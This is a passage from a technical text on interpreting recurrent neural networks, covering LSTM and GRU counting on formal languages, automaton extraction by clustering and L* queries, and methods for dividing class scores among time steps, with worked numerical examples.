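In Hupkes and colleagues' arithmetic network, two of the 15 units changed sharply whenever the running calculation switched from addition to subtraction. One had a negative readout weight and the other had a weight near zero, so two similar traces had very different direct effects on the answer. The traces also don't show whether either unit computed the switch, so Hupkes and colleagues tested for it with diagnostic classifiers, small models trained to read a quantity from the whole hidden state. The second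 unit's role isn't clear from its readout weight either, because a unit with almost no effect on the answer at the last step can still change other units through the recurrent weights at an earlier step.

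## Saturated gates as counters and finite-state machines

An LSTM cell whose gates are fully open or fully closed can do exact arithmetic on whole numbers. With the forget and input gates at 1 and a candidate value of 1 or −1, the cell update becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} \pm 1$, so the cell counts up or down. Other gate settings hold the count or reset it to zero.

In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used these settings to show that an LSTM can count without a built-in limit and a GRU cannot. They assumed that a network stores its state with finite precision and takes one step per input symbol, as networks do in practice. Older proofs that a recurrent network can simulate any computer program need unlimited precision and time.

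### Classifying strings of a's and b's

The standard test is to decide whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, written $a^n b^n$. A finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads, cannot do this for every $n$, because it would need a separate state for each possible number of a's. A network can do it with a counter that goes up at each a and down at each b, but it must also check the order of the symbols, because "abab" brings the count back to zero too.

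Four LSTM cells with saturated gates are enough:

- The counter adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b.
- The phase cell stores a 1 when a b arrives and otherwise keeps its value.
- The order cell adds 1 whenever an a arrives after a b.
- The surplus cell adds 1 whenever a b arrives and the counter is already at zero or below.

The order and surplus cells need gates that combine the current symbol with the previous hidden state. Let $x_a$ be 1 for an a and 0 for a b, and let every output gate be 1. The order cell's input gate could be $\sigma\big(K(x_a + h_{\text{phase}} - 1.5)\big)$. Once a b has appeared, $h_{\text{phase}} = \tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, so $x_a + h_{\text{phase}} - 1.5$ is positive only for an a that follows a b. A large $K$ makes the gate close to 1 in that case and close to 0 in all others.

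| Symbol read | Counter | Phase | Order errors | Surplus errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A suitable logit is $0.5 - h_{\text{counter}} - 3(h_{\text{order}} + h_{\text{surplus}})$. It is 0.5 for "aabb", which the network accepts. For "aab" the counter ends at 1 and the logit is −0.26. For "abb" the counter is already at zero when the last b arrives, and the surplus error brings the logit to −1.02. For "abab" the counter returns to zero, but the order error brings the logit to −1.78.

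The surplus cell is there because a linear readout of one counter can't distinguish zero from all other values. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) points out that a saturated LSTM compares a count with a threshold, while a classical counter machine checks whether the count equals zero.

A second counter that goes up on b and down on c extends the method to $a^n b^n c^n$. But counters are not enough to recognize palindromes with a marker in the middle. A network must reach a different state for each possible first half, and there are $2^m$ first halves of length $m$ over two letters. Weiss and colleagues show that a machine with $k$ counters and $|Q|$ other states can reach at most $|Q|(2m+1)^k$ configurations after reading $m$ letters. For large $m$ this is less than $2^m$, so two different first halves must end in the same configuration.

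### The GRU's limit

A GRU unit always stays between −1 and 1, so it cannot hold a total that keeps growing. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, derived the exact consequence by multiplying all of a network's weights by $N$ and letting $N$ grow without limit, which drives every gate to 0 or 1. Each GRU unit then either copies its old value or takes −1 or 1. Starting from zero, it has only three possible values, so $k$ units have at most $3^k$ states. In this limit the GRU recognizes exactly the languages that finite automata recognize. In contrast, $k$ LSTM cells can reach a number of states that grows with the sequence length $n$, roughly as $n^k$.

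A saturated GRU must therefore fail on $a^n b^n$ at some length. If it reads more than $3^k$ a's, it must be in the same state after two different numbers of a's, say $m$ and $n$. It then gives the same answer to $a^m b^m$ and $a^n b^m$, although only the first is balanced.

Ten units, though, allow $3^{10}$ = 59,049 states, and trained GRUs of that size fail on strings of fewer than a hundred symbols, so the number of states can't be what limits them. Training would have to find a way to spread the count over many units, and a finite set of examples doesn't show the network how to carry from one unit to the next.

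A GRU can also count with partly open gates, for example by shrinking a stored value by a fixed fraction each time it reads an a. Weiss and colleagues mention a scheme like this and argue that the GRU could not reverse it to count down. For small values, though, the GRU can nearly reverse a halving, because with the update gate at 0 a candidate of $\tanh(2h)$ nearly doubles $h$. The stored value gets smaller as the count grows, so a little noise would erase the count.

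### How well trained networks count

Weiss and colleagues trained one-layer networks of 10 units on $a^n b^n$ up to $n = 100$ and on $a^n b^n c^n$ up to $n = 50$. They then tested the networks on longer strings and on 1,000 random strings per language with equal or nearly equal counts of each letter.

| Test | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$, longer strings | Correct up to $n = 256$ | Also accepts one b too many when $n > 38$ |
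| $a^n b^n c^n$, longer strings | Correct up to $n = 100$ | Already accepts $a^9 b^{10} c^{12}$ |
| $a^n b^n$, random strings | 100% | 87.0% |
| $a^n b^n c^n$, random strings | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The cell traces match the theory. As the LSTM read 1,000 a's and then 1,000 b's, its cell state clearly showed the counting, although the LSTM misclassified the string. The LSTM for $a^n b^n c^n$ had two counting cells. No GRU unit counted in an obvious way, and on the long string the GRU's activity became erratic after about 1,750 symbols. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) plots the individual steps on a shorter string, where the LSTM moved by about 0.4 for every a and the GRU's steps were uneven. A step of 0.4 works as well as a step of 1, as long as the steps down match the steps up.

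Weiss and colleagues attribute the LSTM's errors on long strings to gates that are not fully saturated, so that a cell might add 0.99 for each a but subtract only 0.98 for each b. A leaking forget gate does even more damage. If it stays at $f$ while the input gate and candidate are perfect, the counter ends a balanced string at

$$c_{2n} = -\frac{(1-f^n)^2}{1-f}$$

instead of zero. With $f = 0.999$ the error is −0.10 for $n = 10$, −0.47 for $n = 22$ and −9.1 for $n = 100$. This gate has a memory span of almost 1,000 steps, which is ample for remembering a sign, yet the count is wrong within a few dozen symbols. Training can make the steps unequal to compensate, but the compensation will fit some lengths better than others.

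*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reported a one-unit LSTM that counts up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, tested whether such counting stays accurate on longer strings. They trained ten one-unit LSTMs to track whether a string of brackets was complete, using strings of up to 50 brackets. All ten were almost perfect on strings of up to 100, but none processed a single string of 1,000 without an error. The first error came after 917 symbols on average, compared with 473 for one-unit GRUs. On a quick inspection, they found saturation in only a few networks, and longer training did not produce it.

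When the string was 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most of the LSTMs failed shortly before the end because their counters reached zero too early. A leaking forget gate would cause this.

Merrill trained plain networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with two hidden units, to predict each next character of $a^n b^n c$ with $n$ up to 1,000, and tested them on $n$ from 2,000 to 2,200. All three reached at least 99.9% accuracy, so the plain networks and GRUs counted, even though in theory they should be finite-state. Merrill suggests that networks learn to count better when they are trained to predict every character than when they are trained on a single label at the end, as classifiers usually are.

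He then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state at each step. The LSTM stayed at 99.9%, while the GRU fell to 53.9% and the plain network to 49.9%. All three still predicted every final c correctly, but for the GRU and the plain network this probably doesn't show success, because a network that predicted c after every b would do the same. It would also get the a's right and the b's wrong, and so score about 50%. The saturated theory seems to be a better description of the strategies that survive noise than of everything a trained network can do.

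### Extracting an automaton by clustering

Few classifiers have a counter visible in a trace. Another way to find a network's procedure is to build a finite automaton that behaves as the network does. An automaton has a start state, a label for each state, and a next state for every combination of state and symbol. For example, an automaton needs only two states to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, because each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

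Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, ran a trained network on a set of sequences, recorded the hidden state after every symbol and grouped the recorded vectors into clusters. Each cluster became one state of the automaton. They then counted how often each symbol $s$ took the network from cluster $i$ to cluster $k$, and kept only the most frequent destination:

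$$T(i,s) = \arg\max_k N_s(i,k).$$

A state accepts if the network's own readout gives a positive label to the center of its cluster.

The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of test sequences on which the automaton $A$ and the network $R$ give the same label:

$$F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[A(x^{(m)}) = R(x^{(m)})\big].$$

Fidelity is different from accuracy, which compares labels with the truth. It is also narrower than faithfulness, because it involves only the outputs.

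Hou and Zhou compared four networks with zero to three gates. The one-gate network was the minimal gated unit (MGU), whose single forget gate performs the functions of both gates in a GRU. On one task the automaton had to pick out "0110" among all four-digit binary strings, and on another it had to reject strings containing "000". A third task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative using automata with only two states.

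| Network | Gates | States needed for 100% accuracy on "0110" | States needed for 70% accuracy on "000" | Fidelity on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 11.0 | 72.2 | 72.9% |
| MGU | 1 | 6.0 | 13.6 | 74.9% |
| GRU | 2 | 11.2 | 159.4 | 72.1% |
| LSTM | 3 | 14.6 | 31.8 | 75.1% |

The figures are averages over five training runs. Hou and Zhou conclude that a network should have gates, but as few as possible. The MGU does best on the two artificial tasks, but the number of gates doesn't explain the rest of the table, since on "000" the LSTM needed far fewer states than the GRU. The GRU's true average is even higher, because three of its five runs had not reached 70% with 200 states. A hand-written four-state automaton solves "000" perfectly, so most of the extracted states must come from the networks' imperfect learning or from the clustering. Clustering only $h_t$ would cause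 an additional problem for the LSTM, because its next state also depends on $c_t$.

In the film-review automata, words such as "wonderful" and "spectacular" led to the accepting state, and words such as "dullest" and "confusing" led to the rejecting one. Hou and Zhou overstate the case when they take the agreement between automaton and network as evidence that the automaton reflects the network's decision process. A second clustering method raised fidelity to at most 77.8%, while guessing would agree with a balanced two-class network half the time. They also built the automata from the test reviews, so the figures don't measure agreement on new reviews. And a two-state automaton can't weigh five favorable words against four critical ones, because each word can only set the state, switch it or leave it unchanged.

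### Extraction by queries and counterexamples

Clustering requires choosing the number of states in advance. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids this with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query, and here the trained network is the teacher.

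A membership query is a request for the label of a string, which the network can supply directly. L* treats two prefixes as leading to the same state until it finds an ending that gives them different labels. Once it has a complete automaton, it uses an equivalence query to check whether the automaton is right and, if not, to get a string that the automaton mislabels.

A network cannot answer an equivalence query directly, so Weiss and colleagues build a second, rough automaton by dividing the network's state space into regions, starting with one. They explore both automata in parallel, and when the two conflict, they run the network on the strings in question. If L*'s automaton is wrong, they return the string to L* as a counterexample, and if the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions. Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement with the network, and the final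 automaton contains only states that some actual input required.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on 54 GRUs and LSTMs trained on randomly generated automata with 5 or 10 states. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, they recovered the original automaton exactly in 36 cases. Average fidelity was at least 99.8% in every group of GRUs, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. Seven of the nine groups of LSTMs did about as well, but the other two averaged only 91% to 94%. In one of those two, an extraction stopped at two states when the original automaton had five.

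### What fidelity leaves untested

High fidelity on one set of strings may not extend to others. Weiss and colleagues also trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced brackets mixed with letters. Each counterexample led L* to an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, and both automata had reached eight levels when time ran out. Their fidelity on the training strings was 99.98%, but neither automaton could handle arbitrarily deep nesting, even if its network could.

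Fidelity on random strings can be misleading when one class is rare. For an LSTM that recognized simple e-mail addresses, clustering produced an automaton that rejected every string. This automaton would have almost perfect fidelity on random strings, because hardly any of them are e-mail addresses. The query method showed that the LSTM wrongly accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, even though it had scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. L* could not find a small automaton for this network, and the 134-state automaton it produced did little better than chance on the training strings.

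No known quick check can replace sampling in general. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that certain comparisons between an automaton and a recurrent network are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves them efficiently in every case, and argues that the proof extends to LSTMs and GRUs.

Standard extraction also needs a finite list of input symbols, which suits words but not voltages or reflectances. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) address this with lattice automata, which can read very large or infinite alphabets. They compare their method with earlier ones on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform on a heartbeat trace. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*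 (2026) studies tree automata, which earlier researchers had used to extract context-free grammars. These grammars can describe nesting of any depth.

### Does the automaton describe the internal process?

An automaton may give the same labels as a network without working in the same way. This objection applies especially to L*, because it learns from labels alone and looks for the smallest automaton that fits them. In the bracket experiment, the automata extracted from an LSTM and a GRU both stopped at eight levels of nesting, even though an LSTM can count brackets in a single cell and a saturated GRU cannot.

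Part of the automaton must nevertheless exist in the network. If two beginnings of a string get different labels when followed by the same ending, the network must have been in different states after reading those beginnings, since identical states would have produced identical labels. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a stronger result, which Casey proved in 1996. If a recurrent network robustly models a regular language, meaning one that a finite automaton can recognize, it must organize its states to correspond to that automaton. But a network like the e-mail classifier has not learned its language robustly, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The 2026 paper changes the network's design and training to make extraction easier. This may produce a better automaton, but it would explain the modified network, not the one already in use.

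Building the automaton from the hidden states gives more direct evidence. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) did this throughout training for a network that learned to detect whether its input contained an odd number of 1s, treating every distinct hidden state as a state of the automaton. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for each training sequence. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and once the automaton had become finite, the network was correct at all lengths. It had trained only on sequences of up to 10 symbols but still worked on sequences of 10,000. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states led to the same later outputs.

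This network contained an automaton, though not always the smallest one, because states for short sequences could stay separate even when they were equivalent. L* would have returned two states and missed the duplicates. The network had no gates, so the result still needs to be repeated on an LSTM or a GRU.

Swapping states between strings would test an automaton extracted from any trained network. This means copying the network's full state, including $c_t$ in an LSTM, from one string into the middle of another, then running the network on the rest of the second string. The later labels should stay the same if the automaton assigns both strings to the same state at the swap, and otherwise should change exactly where the automaton predicts.

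## Dividing a class score among time steps

An extracted automaton describes a network's behavior on every input string. Researchers usually explain why a network classified a single review as negative by dividing that review's class score among its words. The LSTM seems well suited to this because its cell state is a sum with one term per time step.

### Unrolling the cell state

Each cell state depends on the one before it through $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$. Replacing $c_{t-1}$ with its own update, and repeating this back to $c_0 = 0$, gives

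$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t, \qquad e_t = \left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\right) \odot i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t .$$

The share $e_t$ is the content written at step $t$, scaled down by every later forget gate. For the three-step cell that read a favorable and then critical review, the shares are

$$
\begin{aligned}
e_1 &= 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.8 = 0.36 \\
e_2 &= 0.5 \times 0.2 \times (-0.5) = -0.05 \\
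e_3 &= 0.8 \times (-0.6) = -0.48 .
\end{aligned}
$$

They add up to −0.17, the final cell state.

The sum is exact, but it treats the gates as fixed even though they depend on the inputs. The cell was at 0.62 after step 2, and step 3 lowered it by 0.79. Of that drop, 0.48 came from new criticism and 0.31 from erasing earlier praise. Step 3's share of the sum includes only the 0.48.

One could also give each step the change it made to the cell state. That division is exact too:

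| Step | Share in the unrolled sum | Change in the cell state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Total | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The unrolled sum subtracts erased content from the step that wrote it, while the step-to-step changes in the score count the loss at the step that erased it. Both divisions add up to the correct total, so a correct total is weak evidence that a division is right.

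A division that holds the gates fixed leaves out more when the network relies more on its gates. In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested this reliance by replacing the candidate with a linear function of the current word. Each word then had the same candidate in every sentence, and earlier words could affect its contribution only through the gates. On the Penn Treebank, the perplexity of a medium-sized language model improved slightly, from 83.9 to 80.5. When they instead removed the gates and kept the recurrent candidate, it rose to 140.9. Question answering, parsing and translation showed a similar pattern.

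For the simplified network, the unrolled sum would show how much of each word was kept, but it would not credit the words that determined that amount. None of the four tasks involved classifying a whole sequence, but the results suggest that leaving out the gates' inputs is not a minor omission.

### Cell-state scores and phrase rules

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, turned the unrolled sum into word scores. The cell state still has to pass through a tanh, the output gate and the readout, so they added the shares one at a time and recorded how much each addition changed the logit. If $w_y$ holds the readout weights for class $y$, the score of step $t$ is

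$$S_t = w_y^{\top}\left(o_T \odot \left[\tanh\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t} e_k\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t-1} e_k\Big)\right]\right).$$

The scores add up to the logit, apart from any readout bias. For the three-step cell, with a readout weight of 1 and the output gate fully open, the scores are 0.345, −0.045 and −0.469. The tanh makes little difference here, but it can matter a lot when the cell state is large. If two steps each leave a share of 2 in a cell, the first gets a score of 0.964 and the second only 0.035. The scores differ only because of the steps' order, since the first share already brings the tanh close to its limit.

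Murdoch and Szlam also tried the successive changes $\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(c_{t-1})$. These gave noisier scores with more false positives, which they attributed to leaving out the effect of later forget gates. When an LSTM had to find a film's actors in an encyclopedia article, the cell-state scores highlighted "it stars" and the actor's name and were near neutral for most other words, while the successive changes varied widely from word to word.

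They then used the scores to extract rules. They exponentiated each score, so that 1 means no effect, and collected runs of up to five words whose values exceeded 1.1. For each phrase, they divided its average contribution to one class, over all its occurrences, by its average contribution to the other class. The rule-based classifier assigns a new review the class of the highest-ranked phrase it contains. Typical phrases were "hidden gem" for positive reviews and "not worth the money" for negative ones.

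On Yelp business reviews, these rules were 86.5% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews, the rules were 76.2% accurate, compared with 87.3% for the LSTM. The phrases clearly carry much of the information that separates the classes, although accuracy measures how often the rules match the true labels, not how often they match the LSTM's answers.

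Some of the rules' errors come from giving a phrase the same class wherever it appears. "Gets the job done" is usually positive, but one critic wrote that a film "gets the job done" and then called it a sleepy afternoon rental. The LSTM correctly classified the sentence as negative, but the rules did not. A phrase's original scores vary with context, and averaging them discards that variation.

### REAT for GRUs and LSTMs

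An exact division is simpler for a GRU, which has no separate cell state. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, introduced REAT, short for recurrent attribution, for any network whose update has the form

$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + n_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the proportion of the old state that the network keeps and $n_t$ is what it adds. The score of step $t$ is what that step added, reduced by everything the network later forgot:

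$$S_t = w_y^{\top}\left[(h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \alpha_k\right].$$

In a GRU, $\alpha_t$ is the update gate $z_t$, and the bracketed difference is $(1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$. The division is exact once the gates and candidates are fixed.

The LSTM's hidden state does not follow this form, because a tanh and an output gate separate it from the cell state. Du and colleagues drop the tanh, approximate $c_t$ by $h_t / o_t$, and obtain $\alpha_t = f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$. This approximation can credit a time step with content that its input did not add to the cell. Suppose a cell holds 3, the next input gate is 0, the forget gate is 0.5 and the output gate stays at 1. The cell falls to 1.5, but the hidden value falls only from 0.995 to 0.905. REAT attributes half of the old hidden value, 0.498, to earlier steps and the other 0.41 to the current word, although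 that word added nothing to the cell.

The LSTM scores still add up to the logit, as they would for any choice of $\alpha_t$, because the intermediate terms cancel. Setting every $\alpha_t$ to 1 scores each step by the change in the hidden state, while setting them all to 0 assigns the entire logit to the last step. The division among time steps can therefore be justified only by an argument for the particular $\alpha_t$ used.

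Du and colleagues also score phrases, partly to capture cases such as "not dislike", in which one word reverses another. For a phrase that runs from step $q$ to step $r$, the score is

$$S_{q:r} = w_y^{\top}\left[\Big(h_r - \prod_{j=q}^{r}\alpha_j \odot h_{q-1}\Big) \odot \prod_{k=r+1}^{T}\alpha_k\right].$$

This formula expands to exactly the sum of the phrase's word scores, so a phrase score adds no information about the reversal. If REAT captures the reversal at all, it does so in the individual word scores, for example because the network has already processed "not" when it computes the candidate for "dislike".

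The scores can still lead to a useful test. An LSTM classified a sentence as negative with 99.97% confidence, although the sentence called an actor "talented and terribly charismatic". REAT gave "terribly" the largest share of the negative score. When Du and colleagues replaced that word with "extremely" or "very", the prediction changed to strongly positive. This confirms that "terribly" mattered in this sentence, which the heatmap alone could only suggest.

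REAT can miss an early word's effect when that effect passes through a later candidate state. Suppose a GRU solves Fan's temporal XOR task by comparing the first and last tokens at the last step and overwriting its state with the answer, so that $z_T = 0$. REAT then gives the whole score to the last token and none to the first, even though changing either would change the label.

### Contextual decomposition

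Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, tried to separate what a phrase contributes alone from what it contributes in combination with other words. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits both LSTM states at every step:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^{c} + \gamma_t^{c}.$$

The $\beta$ parts come from the chosen phrase alone. The $\gamma$ parts contain everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. After the last step, $w_y^{\top}\beta_T$ is the phrase's score. The LSTM does not change, but each phrase needs its own calculation.

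The difficulty is that a gate is a nonlinear function of a sum. Before dividing the cell update, one has to decide how much of the gate's value comes from the current word, the phrase's part of the previous state, the rest of that state and the bias. Murdoch and colleagues add these terms in every possible order and average the change that each one makes. For a tanh with two inputs, the first gets

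$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].$$

If both inputs are 1, each gets 0.48, and the two shares sum to $\tanh(2) = 0.96$. A fixed order would give 0.76 to the first and 0.20 to the second. Averaging over orders is the idea behind the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Murdoch and colleagues use the same procedure for the sigmoid, but always add the bias first because this worked better.

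Writing the gates and candidates as sums expands each product in the cell update into many products. Those that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, go into $\beta^c$, and any product with a factor from outside the phrase goes into $\gamma^c$.

Suppose a cell reads "not good". At "good", its input gate is 0.2, which divides into 0.5 from the bias, 0.3 from "good" and −0.6 from "not". The candidate is 0.8 and comes entirely from "good". The contributions at this step are:

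| Phrase | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | $(0.5 + 0.3) \times 0.8$ | 0.64 |
| "not" | no content of its own | 0 |
| "not good" | $(0.5 + 0.3 - 0.6) \times 0.8$ | 0.16 |

The interaction is the contribution of the whole phrase minus the contributions of its parts, $0.16 - 0.64 - 0 = -0.48$. "Good" favors a positive answer, and "not" suppresses that effect by closing the gate. To reverse the meaning completely, "not" would also have to make the candidate negative.

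Murdoch and colleagues made the same subtraction for negated phrases in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Interaction scores differed clearly between phrases that negate something bad, such as "isn't a bad film", and phrases that negate something good, such as "isn't very interesting". In "used to be my favorite", their method gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative.

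They count this as a success for contextual decomposition, but a low score for "favorite" is not necessarily a mistake. If the earlier words had closed the gates to it, the word would have had little positive effect in that sentence. The comparison shows that contextual decomposition can recover what "favorite" means apart from its context. People reading the heatmap would probably expect to see that meaning, but it can differ from the word's effect on the classification.

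The result also depends on which products are assigned to the phrase. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, count 15 kinds of product in the cell update, and the original method assigns five of them to the phrase. They studied a language model that must choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The keys on the table are". The subject, "keys", determines the form of the verb, while the words between them determine when the verb should come. If those words act through the gates, the original method removes part of the subject's score at every step.

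Jumelet and colleagues therefore credit a phrase for its own content even when other words affect the gate, but not for gating the content of other phrases. Under this version, "good" in the example above contributes $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ and "not" contributes 0. The interaction is now 0 instead of −0.48, although the cell is the same in both calculations.

With their version, they found that the model's default was the singular. Plural verbs depended strongly on a plural subject, but singular verbs depended much less on a singular one. They also objected to always adding the bias first, because this inflates the bias's share. Using every order changed their figures but not their conclusions. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points to a remaining source of error in how contextual decomposition divides credit between a phrase and its interactions.

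The original method divides every gate except the output gate, which Murdoch and colleagues left whole because dividing it did not improve their results. A word outside the phrase can therefore change the phrase's score through the output gate, whereas the same influence through an input gate would count as an interaction.

### Relevance propagation through a gate

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit and works backwards. It gives every neuron an amount of relevance and passes this on to the neurons that fed it. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, adapted the method to LSTMs and GRUs. If neuron $j$ has the value $a_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and relevance $R_j$, neuron $i$ receives

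$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(a_j)}\, R_j .$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added, and in the default version the bias absorbs its own share.

This rule works for sums but not for the products that gates create. In each product, Arras and colleagues call one factor the gate and the other the source, or signal. The signal is the candidate at the input gate, the old cell state at the forget gate and the squashed cell state at the output gate. Their rule is

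$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}} .$$

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) applies this to the cell state. If the candidate depends only on the current input, the relevance of each step is the content it writes to the cell, multiplied by all later forget gates and a constant. This gives the same division as the unrolled sum, with shares of 0.36, −0.05 and −0.48 for the three-step cell.

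In a standard LSTM, the candidate also depends on $h_{t-1}$, so relevance propagation passes part of the candidate's relevance back to earlier words. This is an advantage over the cell-state scores and REAT, which stop at the candidate. In the temporal XOR example, relevance propagation could give the first token some of the credit for the final candidate.

Gradients divide a product differently. The derivative of $p = gs$ with respect to $g$ is $s$, and the derivative with respect to $s$ is $g$. Each derivative measures the effect of a small change in that factor. Multiplying each derivative by its factor's value gives $gs$ twice, so the total is double the product. At step 3 of the small cell, an input gate of 0.8 multiplies a candidate of −0.6 to produce −0.48, so each factor receives −0.48 and the total is −0.96.

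Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the derivatives along a path from a baseline, which stands for missing input, to the actual values. Along a straight path from $(g_0, s_0)$ to $(g, s)$ the shares are

$$A_g = (g - g_0)\,\frac{s + s_0}{2}, \qquad A_s = (s - s_0)\,\frac{g + g_0}{2},$$

and they always add up to $gs - g_0 s_0$.

| Method | Gate, 0.8 | Candidate, −0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
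| Plain gradient | −0.60 | 0.80 | not a division |
| Gradient times value | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.96 |
| Integrated gradients, both factors from 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, gate from 0.5 and candidate from 0 | −0.09 | −0.39 | −0.48 |
| Relevance propagation | 0 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

The second baseline for integrated gradients is more realistic, since a gate with no input and no bias has a value of 0.5. In practice, the path starts from a neutral input sequence, such as word vectors set to zero, and the gates change along the path. Murdoch and colleagues used a sequence of periods for this input and had to experiment considerably to get reasonable values.

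The table covers only the product. Passing the gate's share back to the words requires the slope of the sigmoid, which is close to zero when the gate is saturated. A gradient taken at the actual input therefore also gives almost no credit to a word that has pushed a gate firmly open or shut. Integrated gradients can credit such a word if the gate passes through intermediate values between the baseline and the actual input.

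### The case for giving gates no credit

Arras and colleagues give two reasons for their rule in the 2017 paper and its sequel. The first is that gates control the flow of information rather than carry it themselves. The second is that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where a nearly closed gate leaves only a small product, which then receives little relevance from the layers above. The rule therefore still accounts for the gate's value, which determines how much relevance is available to the signal.

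The 2019 chapter by Arras and colleagues adds a mathematical argument. It models the relevance of the product as a constant times $\sigma(a_g)\tanh(a_s)$, where $a_g$ and $a_s$ are the inputs to the gate and the signal. It then expands this function around the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the function is zero only when $a_s = 0$. The derivative with respect to $a_g$ is also zero there, so the first-order expansion assigns all the relevance to the signal. The result is exact if the signal has no tanh, and approximate otherwise.

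The argument is sound if the question is how the product differs from one with the same gate and no signal. Asking what would have happened with the gate nearly shut requires a different reference point. A gate of 0.001 does not make the product exactly zero, but it removes almost all of the signal.

There is also a practical reason to give the gate no relevance. Rules that divide the relevance between the gate and the signal, either equally or in proportion to their inputs, did little better than chance on standard LSTMs in Arras and colleagues' word-removal test. Any relevance given to a gate must be passed back through its many inputs, which can spread credit over words that had little to do with the answer.

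The rule also lets some modifying words receive credit. In the 2017 heatmaps for the class "very negative", "n't" counted against the class when it preceded "waste" and in favor of it when it preceded "worth". A word can affect a candidate as well as a gate, and it can receive relevance through the candidate. The network was also bidirectional, with one of its two LSTMs reading each sentence backward. That LSTM had already processed "waste" when it reached "n't", so the content it wrote at "n't" could reflect both words.

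### An input that only opens a gate

The rule fails when an important input acts only through a gate. Arras and colleagues built a small game in which an agent moves along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the final reward from the sequence of events. It stored the fact that the agent had the moneybag and used this to open the input gate of a cell that counted coins.

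With the signal-only rule, relevance propagation assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, even though the reward would have been zero without the moneybag. When the researchers let some relevance pass through the input gates, the explanation included the moneybag and the moves that led to it. A small part of the relevance became trapped in the gates. The simplified LSTM had no forget or output gates, and its gates received input only from other memory cells, so it separated content from control unusually clearly.

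The unrolled sum, REAT and signal-only relevance propagation hold gates fixed and trace which inputs' content reached the output. An input can therefore score zero even if it decided the class by letting that content through or erasing the evidence against it. Contextual decomposition can record this effect as an interaction, but only if the chosen phrase includes both the word that acted on the gate and the word whose content it affected, and only under the original assignment of products.

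Gates may also carry information. Arras and colleagues found that their signal-only rule gave worse results on simple arithmetic when they added more memory cells to the LSTM. They suggest the network had begun to store the numbers in its gates. This weakens the first reason for the rule, since training does not force a network to use its gates only for control.

### Giving every hidden state its own readout

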